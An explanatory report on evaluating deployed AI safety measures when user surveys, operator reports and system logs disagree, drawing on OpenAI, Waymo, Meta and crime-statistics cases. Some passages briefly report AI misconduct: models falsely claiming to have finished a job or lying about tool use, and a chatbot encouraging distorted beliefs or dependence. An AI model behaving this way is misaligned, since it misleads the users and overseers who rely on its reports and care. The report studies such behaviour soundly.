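# Judging a deployed AI safety measure when user surveys, operator reports and system logs disagree

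## What is being judged, and who reports on it

A *safety measure* is a change made to an AI system after its public release, or to the way people run it, in order to reduce harm. Judging a measure means finding out whether it reduced harm to people, and by how much. The evidence comes from users' survey answers and complaints, incident reports by staff at the organisation that runs the system, and the system's automatic logs. For the same measure, one source can easily indicate less harm while another indicates more.

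### Filters, models and fixes

A content filter checks text on its way to or from an AI model and withholds or alters some of it. The crudest kind searches for listed words. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, point out that such a filter will block the term "self-harm" in a public health campaign as well as in a message from someone in crisis. OpenAI offers a looser version of the same idea in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The chatbot may respond more cautiously on graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges or sexual roleplay when the setting described in OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* is on.

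A developer can also change the model itself. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to update ChatGPT's default model so that it would better recognise signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and emotional dependence, and guide people toward help. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that replies falling short of its own standards became 65 to 80% less frequent.

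The third instance is a software fix in a vehicle. In autumn 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, found that some of its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights went off. Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which the agency published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A new release had changed how the software predicts what other road users intend, so it sometimes computed that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved the car out of the way. Between 5 and 17 November 2025 Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that clearing the road no longer took priority over staying stopped.

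A *user* is anyone who uses the system or is directly affected by it. Children boarding a school bus count as users of a nearby driverless car, even if they have never ridden in one. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system for users, including its staff. Waymo writes the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service, so its reports are both operator and developer reports. A school that buys a chatbot is also an operator, but it may know very little about the underlying model.

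A *system log* is the automatic record of what the system did, along with any counts people compute from it. Footage of a passing car from a school bus camera is not part of the car's log, so the company under scrutiny does not control it, which makes it useful.

### From switching a measure on to less harm

A measure is meant to achieve its purpose through several steps. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on evaluation, recommends that evaluators draw these steps as a chain, from inputs to outputs, outcomes and impact, before they collect any data. They should also write down what they are assuming at each link and why a step might fail. In the chain for an AI safety measure, the operator switches the measure on, the system behaves differently, users have a different experience, and fewer of them come to harm.

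Development organisations use a similar set of levels. Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, describe four: the model's outputs, the product around the model, the feelings and behaviour of users, and the final social outcome. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* defines the question at the bottom level as whether the AI behaves the way its makers want.

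Whether the operator switched the measure on is the easiest thing to establish. Waymo could confirm this for every affected car, because it owns them all and knows which software each one runs. But a finished rollout is evidence only that the measure was delivered, not that it works.

The log is the natural source for changed behaviour. It can cover every reply or every journey, and it doesn't depend on anyone remembering what happened or deciding to report it. It is much weaker on what happened to people afterwards. Schwartz and Waters observe that internal usage data can show how many logins and requests there were but rarely links them to outcomes such as quality or safety.

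Users know first-hand what the experience was like. Logs contain traces of it, such as an abandoned conversation, but these are ambiguous. Fuletra and You note that a drop-off might come from poor usability, a weak model, unclear content or mistaken expectations. Operators learn of an experience when someone complains or a staff member notices that something is wrong.

Harm itself is the hardest to observe. Some harms, such as collisions, leave a firm record. Waymo has stressed that no collisions occurred in the school bus incidents, but this is thin evidence of safety. In January 2026 the company's cars had at least two dozen violations in Austin, Texas, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If each pass carried the same independent risk of a collision, zero collisions in 24 passes would be compatible with a risk of nearly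 12% per pass at the 95% confidence level. Other harms, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot, build up over months and may never be recorded.

The chain can also break at a point that nobody considered when designing the measure. On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished its update, one of its cars met a bus loading pupils in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the event partly from video. The car stopped and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. An analyst who checked only whether the software stopped for the bus would count this as a success, although the children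 on the pavement would have seen a violation.

### Indicators and what they stand for

An *indicator* is a measured quantity that people take as a sign of whether the safety measure works. The *construct* is what the indicator is supposed to measure, which in this field is usually harm suffered by users. Either can change without the other. For example, the count of blocked messages rises when a keyword filter blocks messages from a health campaign, although nobody was in danger, and it stays flat when abusive messages use words that are not on the filter's list.

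OpenAI's update shows how wide the gap between indicator and construct can be, even in careful work. Its main indicator is the share of replies that do not fully comply with the company's written description of good behaviour. The construct is presumably something like worsened distress, or a suicide that a better reply might have helped prevent. Compliant replies may well lower that risk, but this is an assumption. OpenAI also reports that its expert clinicians, who judge compliance, reached the same conclusion about a reply in 71 to 77% of cases.

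The measured effect also depends on which cases are judged and what they are compared with. For psychosis, mania and related problems, OpenAI estimated 65% fewer non-compliant replies in recent real traffic than with the August version of the same model. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o, an older model. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, automated scoring put compliance at 92%, up from 27% for the August version, an 89% drop in failures. These figures do not contradict one another, but a claim about how much the update reduced bad replies is incomplete unless it specifies which replies were judged, who or what judged them, and what they were compared with.

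*Prevalence* is the share of all cases in which the harm occurs, and its value depends on what counts as a case. OpenAI's figures for possible signs of psychosis or mania are 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. These figures measure distress among users, not the prevalence of harmful replies, which a changed model can reduce more directly. OpenAI warns that at such low levels, small differences in how it measures can change the reported numbers significantly. An apparent fall may therefore result only from a change in definition.

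### Why a change is not yet an effect

Suppose that an indicator improves after the operator switches the measure on. To credit the measure, one has to know what would have happened without it, which is the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe this directly. Evaluators estimate it from a group or a period that the measure did not touch, and the simplest estimate is the previous month's figure. That choice carries a strong assumption, namely that nothing else changed. In general:

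*observed change = effect of the measure + change that would have come anyway + change in how people or machines record harm*

HM Treasury lists the usual rival explanations for a change as broader trends, coincidence, other interventions and selection bias, which arises when the people or sites compared differ from the start. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates before-and-after designs as weak, particularly with only one measurement before and one after, except in the rare cases where the policy is the only plausible explanation. The *Magenta Book* accepts such a design for a local, single-purpose change in a stable setting with few or no rival explanations. AI systems seldom offer a stable setting. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* notes that they may change during the evaluation and are often introduced alongside other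 reforms. It also notes that digital delivery can help, because an operator can often control who receives a change and when, and so create a comparison group.

The dispute over Waymo's fix is hard to settle largely because there is no estimate of what the cars would have done without it. In January 2026 a company spokesperson claimed "material improvement" since the update, while CBS News counted at least four further violations. The Austin school district had already told Waymo, in a letter now in NHTSA's investigation file, that it knew of 19 illegal passes, five of them after the company's assurance of 5 November. The update did not reach the last car until 17 November, so some of those five passes may have involved cars still running the old software.

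In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents reported in its earlier investigation came after 17 November 2025, according to its opening notice, *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*.

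That is compatible with a large improvement. If there were ten violations a month for two months before a fix and three a month for ten months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by 70%, yet 30 of the 50 incidents would have come after the fix. To tell whether the fix helped, one would need the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period and some idea of how much publicity changed the reporting. The later incidents do show that violations continued, and for a car passing children that may be reason enough to investigate.

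Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do. This may be true, but whether the fix worked depends on how the same cars would have behaved without it.

### A filter in 40 schools

The following example and its figures are invented. A company supplies a tutoring chatbot to 40 schools, and the schools add a filter against harmful replies. A program called a detector checks the replies that pupils see and flags those it classes as harmful, and the company's log records the results. The schools survey 1,500 pupils before adding the filter and 1,500 after. Staff can file an incident report at any time, and between the two periods the schools trained them in how to do so.

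| Source | Indicator | Before | After | Verdict at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System log | Flagged replies among those displayed | 40 per 100,000 | 16 per 100,000 | The filter works: harm is down 60% |
| Pupil survey | Pupils who say they met a harmful reply last month | 6% (90 pupils) | 7% (105 pupils) | The filter does not help, and things may be slightly worse |
| Staff reports | Incident reports per month, all schools | 12 | 30 | Harm has risen to two and a half times its old level |

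A head teacher who saw only the log figures would keep the filter, but one who saw only the incident count would probably ask the company to remove it. The indicators measure different things. The detector picks up the chatbot's behaviour, the survey measures users' experience, and the incident reports include only the problems that reached an adult who wrote them down.

They also measure different things. The log figure is a share of replies and the survey figure is a share of pupils, so the two can diverge even if both are correct. If each pupil now reads two and a half times as many replies as before, pupils see as many flagged replies as they did then. The incident count has no denominator, and the training may have raised it without any change in what happened to pupils.

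The three sources also don't show what would have happened without the filter, so the same table is compatible with filter effects of different sizes. Suppose the company had also updated the underlying model, and the update alone would have reduced flagged replies to 30 per 100,000. The filter would then account for 14 points of the 24-point fall. Suppose instead that pupils had begun to put riskier questions to the chatbot, and that flagged replies would have risen to 50 per 100,000 without the filter. The filter's effect would then be 34 points, larger than the fall in the log.

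## System logs and automated counts

In the invented school example, the log shows a fall from 40 to 16 flagged replies per 100,000. Those figures depend on how the company chose to set up the count and how often the detector is wrong.

### How a count is made

The first step is to decide which replies to check. The schools' supplier runs its detector over every reply that pupils see, but a service with hundreds of millions of users will usually grade a random sample. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates its models' failure rates from real traffic. OpenAI uses roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model, and a language model grades the replies against 19 categories, such as hate, self-harm and lying about tool use.

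Sample size limits how rare a failure can be and still be detected. One bad reply in 100,000 is a rate of 0.001%, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that the true rate has to be about 0.003% before a sample of that size has a 95% chance of catching even one. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence about rarer failures. If the schools' supplier had checked only 10,000 replies in each period, it would have expected four flags before the filter and one or two after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

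Each reply then needs a grader, which may be a list of words, a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples), a language model with written instructions, or a person. Automated graders can process every reply. People understand context better, but they are slow and often disagree with one another.

The count also needs a denominator. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15%, partly the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Measured per message, the rates differ, at 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for attachment. Part of that gap may come from the definitions, because the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs. Meta divides by views of content, so posts that are seen more often count for more.

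The last choice is the time window. If 0.15% of users show signs of attachment each week, the share over four weeks could range from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 0.6%, if they are different people each week. An analyst who compares a weekly figure from before a change with a monthly figure from after it could find a fourfold rise even if the weekly share hadn't changed.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

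*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. The rate of flags in a log mixes correct flags with false ones:

*observed rate = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)*

Epidemiologists met this problem long ago in screening for disease. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment that now carries their names. It is the equation above, solved for the true prevalence:

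*true prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

The numerator subtracts the false flags, and the division scales up what remains to account for the cases the detector missed. The formula only works if the detector flags harmful cases more often than harmless ones. If it flags both equally often, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information about prevalence.

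Suppose the schools' detector has a specificity of 0.9999, so that it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. That is 10 false flags per 100,000 replies, which leaves 30 correct flags before the filter. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the true rate was 37.5 harmful replies per 100,000. After the filter, the same subtraction leaves only 6 correct flags out of 16, and what those 6 imply depends heavily on the sensitivity:

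| Sensitivity after the filter | Harmful replies per 100,000 | Of these, missed by the detector | Change from 37.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 80% fall |
| 0.44 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 64% fall |
| 0.2 | 30 | 24 | 20% fall |
| 0.16 | 37.5 | 31.5 | No change |

So the log could show a 60% fall if the filter works better than it appears to, or if it does nothing.

There is good reason to expect the detector's sensitivity to drop, because filters and detectors often rely on similar word lists or training examples. When they do, the filter removes the harmful replies that the detector would have caught and leaves those it would have missed. If the filter removed 24 of the 30 replies the detector recognises and none of the 7.5 it misses, the sensitivity would fall to 0.44. For the sensitivity to fall to 0.2, the number of missed replies would also have to grow from 7.5 to 24, which filtering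 alone cannot cause. That could happen if pupils who ran into the filter learned to reword their requests, and the chatbot then gave harmful answers in a form that neither program recognises.

The company can find out which case it is in by having people read a random sample of *unflagged* replies. This is tedious, but the log alone can't settle the question. In a sample of 20,000, a careful reader would expect to find about five harmful replies if the filter's sensitivity is 0.2, and probably none if it is still 0.8. The check has to come after the filter goes live, because sensitivity measured beforehand is a poor guide to sensitivity on the mix of replies that remains.

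Uncertainty about specificity is an equally serious problem. If the true figure were 0.9998, the detector would produce 20 false flags per 100,000 replies, more than the 16 flags it raised in total, and the formula would return a negative number of harmful replies. The Bristol Vaccine Centre, which publishes software for these calculations, warns that this can happen and that the method needs exact values for sensitivity and specificity, which are very hard to obtain. Testing the detector on 10,000 replies known to be harmless would not be precise enough, because a single false flag among them would be compatible with anything from fewer than 1 to more than 50 false flags per 100,000. It is easier to read the few flagged replies and discard the false flags by hand, which leaves sensitivity as the only unknown.

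All this assumes that a human reader can reliably recognize a harmful reply. When even experts can't, statisticians can use latent class models to estimate the error rates of several imperfect graders together.

### Rare conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's account of ChatGPT in sensitive conversations is a real example of the same difficulties. The company deployed the changed model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

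OpenAI, in a footnote, compares detecting rare unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimates that one in 10,000 messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Given a million messages, a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag 99 of the 100 that show such signs, along with 9,999 that don't, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. OpenAI describes a trade-off between *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and *recall*, another word for sensitivity, and it accepts some false alarms to get useful recall.

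Because real cases are so scarce, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. For suicide and self-harm, its automated grader rated 91% of the new model's replies compliant with the company's standards, up from 77% for the August version, so failures fell by about 61%. For emotional reliance, compliance rose from 50% to 97%, a 94% drop in failures. In real traffic, the estimated reductions were 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI cautions that error rates on the hard tests are not representative of ordinary use. The two self-harm reductions are similar, which is some reassurance, but OpenAI rolled out other safeguards during the period the 65% covers, so that figure does not isolate the new model's effect.

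Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that the newer model gave 52% fewer undesired answers on self-harm and 42% fewer on emotional reliance than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, which is modest, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. If the disagreement is mostly random, it probably makes the measured improvement smaller than the real one. It would be more worrying if the clinicians shared a preference for a style of reply, such as a gentle tone and a helpline number, that does little for the person reading it.

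Another weakness is that OpenAI uses the same written guides, or taxonomies, of good and bad replies to train the model and to track its performance. This is another case of the filter-and-detector problem, because training will remove the failures that the guides describe, and a grader using the same guides will tend to miss the rest. The clinicians, whose check is partly independent, did find improvement. Their percentages were smaller, but they were measured against a different baseline, so it is unclear whether they reflect this problem.

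OpenAI expects to keep revising its guides and methods, and says that future measurements may not be directly comparable with its current ones. In a 2026 update on "safety summaries", a feature meant to help ChatGPT consider context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes signs of risk that are spread across messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary talk. A grader that looks at one message at a time would miss many of these signs. If OpenAI starts grading longer stretches of conversation, it may well find more risk than before, and its published prevalence could rise even if users are no worse off.

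### Checking a developer's rates from outside

Outsiders generally can't repeat such estimates, because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants agreed to release the transcripts in exchange for free access to a chatbot. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, removed the final reply from each, and had five recent OpenAI models write a new one. They then graded the new replies and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

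Predictions were typically off by a factor of three to four, and 95% were within a factor of about eleven. That is surprisingly accurate for failures whose frequencies span four orders of magnitude, especially since the public conversations were two to three years old. An outside auditor could use the method to tell a common failure from a rare one. It would be much less useful for checking a claim like the schools' 60% fall, because that is a 2.5-fold change, which is smaller than the typical error.

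Comparing two models on the same prompts should work better than estimating either rate alone, since some of the errors cancel. The evidence is moderate. Within each category, models' rankings on WildChat and in real traffic had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The method did detect a quirk specific to GPT-5.1 Thinking, which had learned to use the web search tool as a calculator.

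It did far worse on failures tied to agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In the six categories closest to such work, such as false claims to have finished a job, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so there was little opportunity for these failures.

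The study also did not test the grader. OpenAI used the same grading system on the public and private conversations, so any type of harm the grader overlooks would be missing from both sets of figures, and they would still agree. A second experiment had a related problem. An OpenAI model judged 15 models from four developers, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledged that it might favour its own family. Replacing the judge hardly changed the ranking, but the replacement was another OpenAI model.

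### When recording practice moves the count

Crime statistics offer a much longer record of what happens when the people who keep a count change how they count. The two main series in England and Wales are police records of the crimes that forces learn of and the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police.

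Police counts and survey estimates of crime have moved in opposite directions. Police recorded 3.6 million crimes, excluding fraud and computer misuse, in the year to March 2015 and 5.2 million in the year to March 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* (2026). Over the last ten years of that period, the survey's estimate of violent incidents fell by a third, from 1.5 million to 989,000. The statisticians attribute the rise in the police figures largely to better recording, and regard those figures as a better guide to police activity than to trends in crime.

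In January 2014, amid growing doubts about the police count, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the count's National Statistics designation, an official mark of quality. Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014) noted that the two series had been diverging for a decade, and that serving and former officers had told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated the figures. Sir Andrew Dilnot, who chaired the Authority, told the Public Administration Select Committee that concerns about a lack of regular auditing since 2007–08 went back several years.

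Later in 2014, the police inspectorate, HMIC, examined over 8,000 reports of crime. Its *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* reported that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes the public reported to them. That amounted to more than 800,000 crimes a year. The Independent's *Police failing to record quarter of all sexual offences, says watchdog* gave the unrecorded share as 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violent crime. In the terms used for the school detector, the police record had a sensitivity of about 0.8 for reported crime overall and 0.67 for reported violence.

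Inspections and training then raised the sensitivity of police recording. *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2024) puts recording accuracy at 80.5% in 2014 and 92.4% in 2021–22. If the public had reported the same number of crimes throughout, that improvement would have raised the count by about 15%, from 3.6 million to 4.1 million. The actual count is more than a million higher than that. Some of the remainder probably reflects new offences, changed counting rules and victims' greater willingness to report, and some may be a real increase in crimes that the survey doesn't cover. The regulator said it was unclear why the two series diverged.

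Pressure to record well can also lead to over-recording. Police forces and inspectors told the Office for Statistics Regulation that some forces record doubtful cases because they fear failing an inspection, and the inspectorate believes that several forces now record too much. Something similar could happen at an AI company whose staff know that an auditor will penalise missed cases but not false alarms.

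A count can change sharply when the recording rules change. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified that a thief who uses or threatens violence against shop staff has committed robbery of business property. Recorded robbery of business property rose by 91% over the following year, and total robbery rose by 10%, although robbery of personal property fell by 9%. Anyone who saw only the total could have mistaken the effect of the rule change for an increase in robbery.

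Unlike the police, the operator of an AI system can keep a sample of old replies, run the new version of its detector over them, and compare both periods by the same rules. If privacy rules forbid this, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks to see how much of the change in the count comes from the switch.

The survey also has flaws. Its response rate was 48% in the year to March 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics, which judges the effect on reliability to be small. The survey lost its accreditation for a time because of falling response rates, and regained it in October 2024. The share of people reporting anti-social behaviour recently rose from 35.5% to 40.9%, partly because the survey added new questions. The survey finds so few robbery victims that its estimates vary widely from year to year, so the statisticians prefer police figures for robbery,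 as they do for homicide. A count can therefore be the better source when the harm is severe, rare and hard to overlook.

Hospital records sometimes help show which series to believe. In the year to March 2026, police recorded 8% fewer knife offences and hospitals admitted 5% fewer people for assault with a sharp object. Hospital staff do not follow police counting rules, so the two falls together are better evidence of a real fall than the police figure alone. As of the October 2026 edition of *Crime in England and Wales*, the police series as a whole had still not regained the accreditation it lost more than twelve years earlier.

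### Harm that leaves no entry

The police learned of only 36% of the crimes that people described in the survey, excluding fraud and computer misuse. Better recording could not have added the rest to police figures. AI logs have similar gaps, though for different reasons.

Some harm happens long after the logged conversation. A pupil might read a reply about extreme dieting in March and start skipping meals in May. The log would contain the reply, and perhaps a flag, but not the skipped meals. Nobody could infer those from the number of flags either, because most pupils who read such a reply will ignore it.

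Some harm happens outside the logged system. If pupils who find the filter annoying take their questions to another chatbot on their phones, the schools' log will show fewer harmful replies, partly because the pupils most at risk have left. A drop in total use of the tutoring chatbot might hint at this, but the supplier can't see the other chatbot's replies. Capture-recapture, which estimates unseen cases from the overlap between two lists, wouldn't help much if neither list covers the phones.

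The schools' indicator also misses some harm because it counts harmful replies only among those that pupils see, which excludes any reply the filter blocks. If a pupil asks where to get help with self-harm and the filter withholds a good answer, the indicator stays the same or improves very slightly. The supplier could count blocked replies and have someone read a sample to estimate how often the filter withholds good answers, but someone would still have to ask pupils what they did next.

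## User surveys, ratings and complaints

Operators learn about users' experiences from surveys, ratings inside the product and complaints. These come from different people and help answer different questions, though they are often grouped together as "user feedback".

| Instrument | Who answers | What they recall | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled survey | People whom the operator picks at random and who agree to take part | Their experiences over a fixed period, such as the past week | Users who ignored the invitation or have already quit, and harm that nobody noticed |
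| In-product rating, such as a thumbs-up | Whoever chooses to click | Almost nothing, because the reply is still on the screen | Most conversations, and anything that happens afterwards |
| Complaint | People who are upset enough to complain, know where to do it and expect it to help | One event, usually a bad one | People who put up with the problem, blame themselves or leave |

Of user surveys, ratings and complaints, only surveys have a usable denominator for estimating what share of users were affected. If 90 of 1,500 randomly chosen pupils say they met a harmful reply, the best estimate for all pupils is 6%. Ninety complaints could mean that 90 pupils were affected, or that 9,000 were and few of them complained. But the survey estimate depends on who responds. If pupils who met a harmful reply were twice as likely as others to fill in the questionnaire, 6% of respondents would mean only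 about 3% of all pupils.

### Instagram's survey and its prevalence figure

The best-documented disagreement between a user survey and a company's own count comes from Instagram, where automated systems choose much of what people see. In the summer of 2021 its owner, Meta, ran the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey, which covered 22 kinds of bad experience, from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to misinformation and app crashes. Meta asked each person in a random sample of users about five of the 22, also picked at random. They could answer "yes" for the past seven days, "yes" for longer ago, or "no".

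Meta's public measure is prevalence by views of content, which the company estimates from a labelled sample. The two measures are therefore:

*survey rate = users who say they had the experience in the past seven days / users who answered the question*

*prevalence = estimated views of rule-breaking content / estimated views of all content*

In the survey, 16.3% of users said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram within a week. Meta's public report put nudity and sexual activity at 0.02 to 0.03% of views, according to Newsmax's *Ex-Meta Exec* (2026). The first number is more than 500 times the second. Arturo Bejar, who led user safety work at Facebook until 2015 and consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021, has called the company's statistics misleading.

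Much of the gap arises because one figure is a share of views and the other is a share of users. Suppose that 0.025% of views showed nudity and that these views were spread evenly over users. Someone who looked at 700 posts, stories and clips in a week, or 100 a day, would then have a 16% chance of seeing at least one that showed nudity. A regular user could easily look at that many. Both figures could therefore be correct, and a parent who read "0.02%" as the chance that a child would see such an image would greatly underestimate the risk.

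However, the match is partly luck, because the two measures also cover different things. Prevalence includes only what Meta's rules forbid. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, given to a US Senate subcommittee, Bejar (2023) recalled that well over 90% of the problems people reported to Facebook before 2015 did not technically violate its policies. In half of the cases that teenagers described as most intense, the content looked harmless to the staff who reviewed it. A reviewer working from a sample of views would not catch, for example, a classmate's joke that is cruel to one reader but meaningless to everyone else.

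A company that is reluctant to read private messages will also find it hard to count the sexually explicit images sent through them, but a user who receives one can mention it in a survey. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said in a March 2025 deposition that most sexually explicit images were sent through private messages, and that Meta had to consider users' privacy when reviewing them.

Meta's main objection appears in the same deposition, where Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Rozen's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images*. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, stressed that the 19% figure, for users aged 13 to 15, came from asking users about their experiences, not from reviewing posts. Meta also defends its narrow prevalence measure. A spokesperson said in reply to Bejar that Meta's policies have to be precise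 so that it can enforce them consistently at scale.

This objection is partly right. People asked about the past seven days tend to include events from the week before, which inflates the rate, and some misread the question or answer carelessly. Meta's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Bejar notes that they later revised this to 13%, nearly half the original figure, so such estimates need careful handling. Sampling error, however, is small. In *Zuckerberg, Mosseri & Top Tech Execs Testify in Social Media Addiction Trials*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, says 269,000 people were questioned. That would give roughly 60,000 answers per question and a margin of about 0.3 points either way on the 16.3%.

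Reviewing posts is no substitute for asking users, because only the recipient knows whether an advance was unwanted. Reviews also have measurement problems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 0.06–0.07% in the previous quarter. The company attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which affect how they label samples.

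Meta also said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. In the next edition, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta may be right, but if language models started helping to remove the content and to label the samples at around the same time, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall is real.

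### How few people report, and a better use of the survey

Bejar's best-known numbers come from an email he sent to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021. In surveys, 51% of users said they'd had a bad experience on Instagram in the past week. Of those, 1% reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have had a bad experience, 51 would have reported it and about one would have had the content removed.

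Neither the 1% nor the 51% measures how many users came to harm. The 1% is a *reporting rate*, the share of real incidents that someone reports. The rate for serious harm is probably higher, because BEEF's 22 issues included seeing too many adverts, having trouble posting a picture and feeling that too few people saw one's posts, and hardly anyone would report a piece of content for these. The 51% undercounts the people who had any of the 22 experiences, since each person answered only five of the questions and some will have had one of the other 17.

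In a part of BEEF that got much less attention, Meta compared ordinary users with a *holdout* group, from whom it had withheld changes that some Instagram teams made in the first half of 2021. Users with the changes were significantly less likely to report seeing violent or disturbing images or having difficulty posting, but significantly more likely to report worrying about how Instagram used their data. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

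Comparing two groups that answered the same questions in the same weeks is a much stronger way to judge safety work than comparing 16.3% with 0.02%. If people exaggerate, forget or misdate events, they should do so about equally in both groups, so most of that error cancels out when the two rates are compared. Mosseri's complaint about self-report applies fully to the level of a single survey rate, but much less to the difference between two groups.

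### The survey in the 2026 trials

Bejar presented the contrast between BEEF and prevalence to a jury in Santa Fe in February 2026, in New Mexico's child safety case against Meta. *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms* (Lee, 2026) reported that the state's lawyers said in closing arguments that executives' public assurances often did not match the company's internal studies. Meta's lawyers replied that the company was honest about its imperfect efforts and accused the state of cherry-picking evidence. The jury had to decide whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. A company can mislead the public with an accurate number, so the verdict could not settle whether BEEF or prevalence better measures harm.

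In August Bejar testified again, in a federal case in Oakland brought by four states. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported his testimony that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged. That jury never reached a verdict. According to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), Meta settled in the trial's second week and admitted no wrongdoing.

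The settlement changes what Meta will measure. Meta must give teenagers a better way to report harmful content and respond to 90% of those reports within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). This target is a reasonable standard of service but a poor indicator of harm. If teenagers reported only 1% of their bad experiences, Meta could meet the target while responding to less than 1% of them. A good reporting tool should also increase the number of reports, which a careless reader would mistake for an increase in harm.

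When it announced the settlement, Meta (2026) also said it would regularly evaluate how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences, but it did not say whether it would ask the teenagers themselves. An independent auditor will have access to the company's raw data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the public will still see mainly the view-based figure.

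### When people like a reply that may harm them

In-product ratings don't depend on memory, since people judge what is in front of them. But they are less reliable when the harm is pleasant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work.

The researchers studied *disempowerment*, which they define as a person coming to hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so they rated conversations for *potential*, meaning that the exchange could lead the user in that direction. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief in a plot against them, call a partner "toxic" after hearing only one side of the story,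 or write a series of romantic messages that the user appears to send word for word. The researchers rated 1.5 million conversations using Clio, an automated tool that summarises and groups chats so that staff don't have to read them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, potential for a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor for disempowerment and not as disempowerment itself. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

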